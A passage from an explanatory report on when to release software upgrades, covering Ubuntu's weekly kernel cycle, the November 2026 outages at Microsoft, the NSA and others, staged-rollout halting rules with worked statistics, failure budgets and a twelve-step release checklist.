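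That was still too slow for some flaws. Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026) announced that the kernel team had started a cycle early, on 3 May, to fix a flaw called Copy Fail. In the meantime, the security team sent out a small change that disabled the affected part of the kernel.

*Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the two-week cycle that replaced Canonical's separate regular and security releases in September. A new cycle starts every week, so a new kernel comes out weekly. In the first week, staff build the kernels and check that they start. In the second, they run full tests on certified hardware. A fix therefore takes two weeks to reach users if it just makes the cutoff and three if it just misses.

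Canonical has kept its full tests, but customers who cannot wait for them may install the kernel after the first week and take the risk themselves. For everyone else, the company aims to publish a workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public, if a safe one exists.

At the pace and detection rate of Tandem's Release 1, a week of testing, about 500 hours, would expose roughly 8% of the faults. Canonical's tests probably do better because they target known weak points, but one week of data is too little for any growth curve to reach a stable estimate. Teams that test for only a week have to judge an update mostly by how it behaves in use.

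#### Whether hurried patches caused the November outages

In mid-November 2026, several large organisations had outages within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations:

| Organisation | November | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12–13 | Hidden defect in a network update first installed in the summer |
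| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 | Malfunction in its network |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 | Software bug affecting internal hardware |
| Apple | 17 | Internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 | Scheduled routine maintenance |

(The Microsoft dates come from the company's final report.)

The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Hendrix and Faler nevertheless thought the cluster suggested that the rush to patch was itself causing failures.

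The best evidence for that view is a three-day disruption of the NSA's internal network. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, as saying that some systems did not come back up after staff patched PHP. An unnamed source confirmed Clayton's explanation in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), but the NSA's own statement mentions only maintenance. Even in this case, nobody has published evidence that more testing would have caught the problem.

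The Microsoft case suggests a cause other than an urgent security patch. The company had installed the update in July, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft denied that AI caused the outage and did not tell reporters what the update was for. Apple did not explain the purpose of its update either. Only one of the five outages has a stated link to urgent security patches. For the others, the public record either does not settle the question or suggests another cause.

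A cluster of outages also cannot show that hurried patches are worse than careful ones. If one update in 1,000 causes a serious outage, organisations that install twice as many updates can expect twice as many outages, even if each update is as good as before. Finding out whether updates got worse would require comparing the share that failed before and after the schedules sped up, and none of these accounts includes those figures.

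#### Waiting for others to go first

Many organisations used to let others test their patches. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalls doing this as chief information officer of Chicago, and argues that companies can no longer do so. Attackers have also become quicker. Grantham-Philips and colleagues mention a Google report that attackers use AI to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it repairs, so publishing a patch increases the risk to everyone who has not installed it.

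Whether to wait depends on the patch. Suppose one patch in 100 breaks the hotel's booking program, and other customers discover four out of five of the bad patches within a week. Waiting a week would prevent 0.8 outages per 100 patches. If a break-in would cost ten times as much as an outage, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below one in 1,250. The risk may well be below that for an obscure flaw in a program that outsiders cannot reach, but it was probably far higher for PHP in late October.

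Waiting also works only for faults that show up quickly.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a team gives the upgrade to a small share of users, compares its failures with those of the old version, and widens the release only if the upgrade's failures stay within a limit set in advance. The team needs the old version's failure rate and a count of the upgrade's failures, but not an estimate of remaining faults.

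Suppose the old version fails once in 10,000 hours of use, and the first group of users runs the new one for 100,000 hours. If the new version is equally good, they should see ten failures on average, with random scatter around that number. A team that halts at 16 or more failures will stop an equally good upgrade about 5% of the time. If the new version fails twice as often, the average is 20, and the team will halt it about 84% of the time. The amount of use makes a large difference:

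| Hours of use in the stage | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures expected if nothing has changed | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Halt at | 4 | 16 | 118 |
| Chance of halting an equally good version | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| Chance of halting one that fails twice as often | 14% | 84% | almost 100% |

A stage with 10,000 hours of use would miss most upgrades that doubled the failure rate. If a million users each run a product for an hour a day, the upgrade accumulates 100,000 hours of use in one day if 10% of them have it, and in ten days if 1% do.

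The team should halt at the sixteenth failure. Halting right away adds no false alarms, because the failure count never goes down, and it limits the damage from a very bad version. An upgrade that fails ten times as often as the old one would reach 16 failures after about 16,000 hours. Running several stages does add false alarms. If each of four stages has a 5% false-alarm rate and uses fresh data, the team will halt a good upgrade about 19% of the time.

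The comparison is fair only if the two groups of users are alike. People who volunteer for early versions use software differently from other users, as Microsoft found with Windows Vista. The team should pick the first group at random and compare it with everyone else over the same days, so that holidays and busy periods affect both groups. If the comparison group is only as large as the first group, chance affects both counts, and a test with the same false-alarm rate detects a doubled failure rate only about half the time.

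The percentages also assume that failures happen independently. One broken machine that restarts in a loop can produce 16 failures, so it is safer to count affected users than failures.

#### Failure budgets

A failure budget, or error budget, is the number of failures that a team agrees to accept over a period. The team may release upgrades while the total is below the budget. Once the total reaches the budget, the team releases only repairs until the next period.

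Suppose customers run a program for ten million hours a month and it usually fails once in 10,000 hours, or 1,000 times a month. The team allows 1,200 failures a month, which leaves 200 for upgrades. If an upgrade doubled the failure rate, trying it on a tenth of users and halting it at the sixteenth failure would cause about eight extra failures. Giving it to everyone and taking three days to notice the problem would cause about 100, or half of the 200.

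The budget serves much the same purpose as c in the stopping rules, because somebody still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. But the team can count failures every day, whereas it never sees how many faults remain. A team that repeatedly exceeds its budget also has a reason to test longer that does not depend on any fitted curve.

An error budget needs an exception for urgent security fixes. Otherwise a team that had used up its budget on a faulty feature might leave its customers open to attack for the rest of the month.

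### What a staged rollout misses

Rare failures can pass through every stage. Suppose an upgrade destroys a customer's records once in a million hours of use. A 100,000-hour trial has about a 10% chance of revealing this even once, and a single case would hardly change a failure count that is normally about ten. After the full release, with ten million hours of use a month, it would happen to about ten customers a month. Severe failures therefore need a separate rule, such as halting the release at the first one. Even that rule is not enough for software that could kill people, because no practical trial is long enough to show that the software is safe.

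Other faults cause failures only under conditions that no early stage creates. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's July update passed its load tests, but that the tests concentrated on servers with fewer processor cores, where the defect did less harm. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) names three conditions that triggered the defect in November: reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from Teams to the servers that handle email, and the North American peak in use. Each time a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to a healthy one, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

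The faulty code was months old, so Microsoft could not reverse it quickly with its usual rollback methods, and engineers had to write a new update. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) says the outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day.

Going back to the old version cannot undo some kinds of damage. If the hotel's upgrade stores bookings in a format that the old version cannot read, going back means losing every booking made since the upgrade. If the upgrade charges guests twice, going back does not refund them.

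Security flaws may produce no failures for a team to count, and an attacker who finds one during the first stage has good reason to keep quiet until all users have installed the upgrade. Staging also delays security repairs for most users, so a team may have to release a repair to everyone within hours and accept the greater risk of breaking something.

### A checklist for the decision

1. Record the old version's failure rate, its known faults and the cost of another week with them. If attackers are already using one of those faults, ignore the forecast. Publish a workaround, add only the repair to the old version, and release it as fast as a short test allows.
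2. Count distinct faults against hours of use or testing, and allow for reports that nobody has read yet.
3. Run a trend test. If discovery per hour is not clearly falling, ignore the estimated total and plan only for the next few weeks, using the recent discovery rate.
4. Fit at least two kinds of curve and calculate a release date from each. If the dates are further apart than the delay anyone would accept, do not let the forecast set the date.
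5. Make the same forecast for past releases, using only the data available at the time. If it did no better than assuming a constant discovery rate, use the constant rate.
6. Check whether the code, the number of users or the search tools have changed since the data began. If a new AI tool has just started work, replace the single forecast with one for each plausible level of effort.
7. Work out how many hours of testing a late fix would have to be worth for today to be the right day to stop. If the figure looks too low, keep testing.
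8. Before release, practise going back to the old version, including with data that the new one has written. If there is no way back, test for longer than the stopping rule gives and start with fewer users.
9. Choose the first users at random, and write down the number of hours, the number of failures that will halt the release, and the person who will halt it. Halt at the first case of lost data or injury.
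10. If the failure budget is already spent, release only repairs, whatever the forecast.
11. If the stages go well but the forecast was poor, widen the release and keep the support staff that the higher forecast would require. If the forecast was good but the stages go badly, halt.
12. Keep watching after everyone has the upgrade, particularly at the first seasonal peak and the first time a large part of the system is out of service. Keep the means of reversing the change until then, and record the forecast beside the result.
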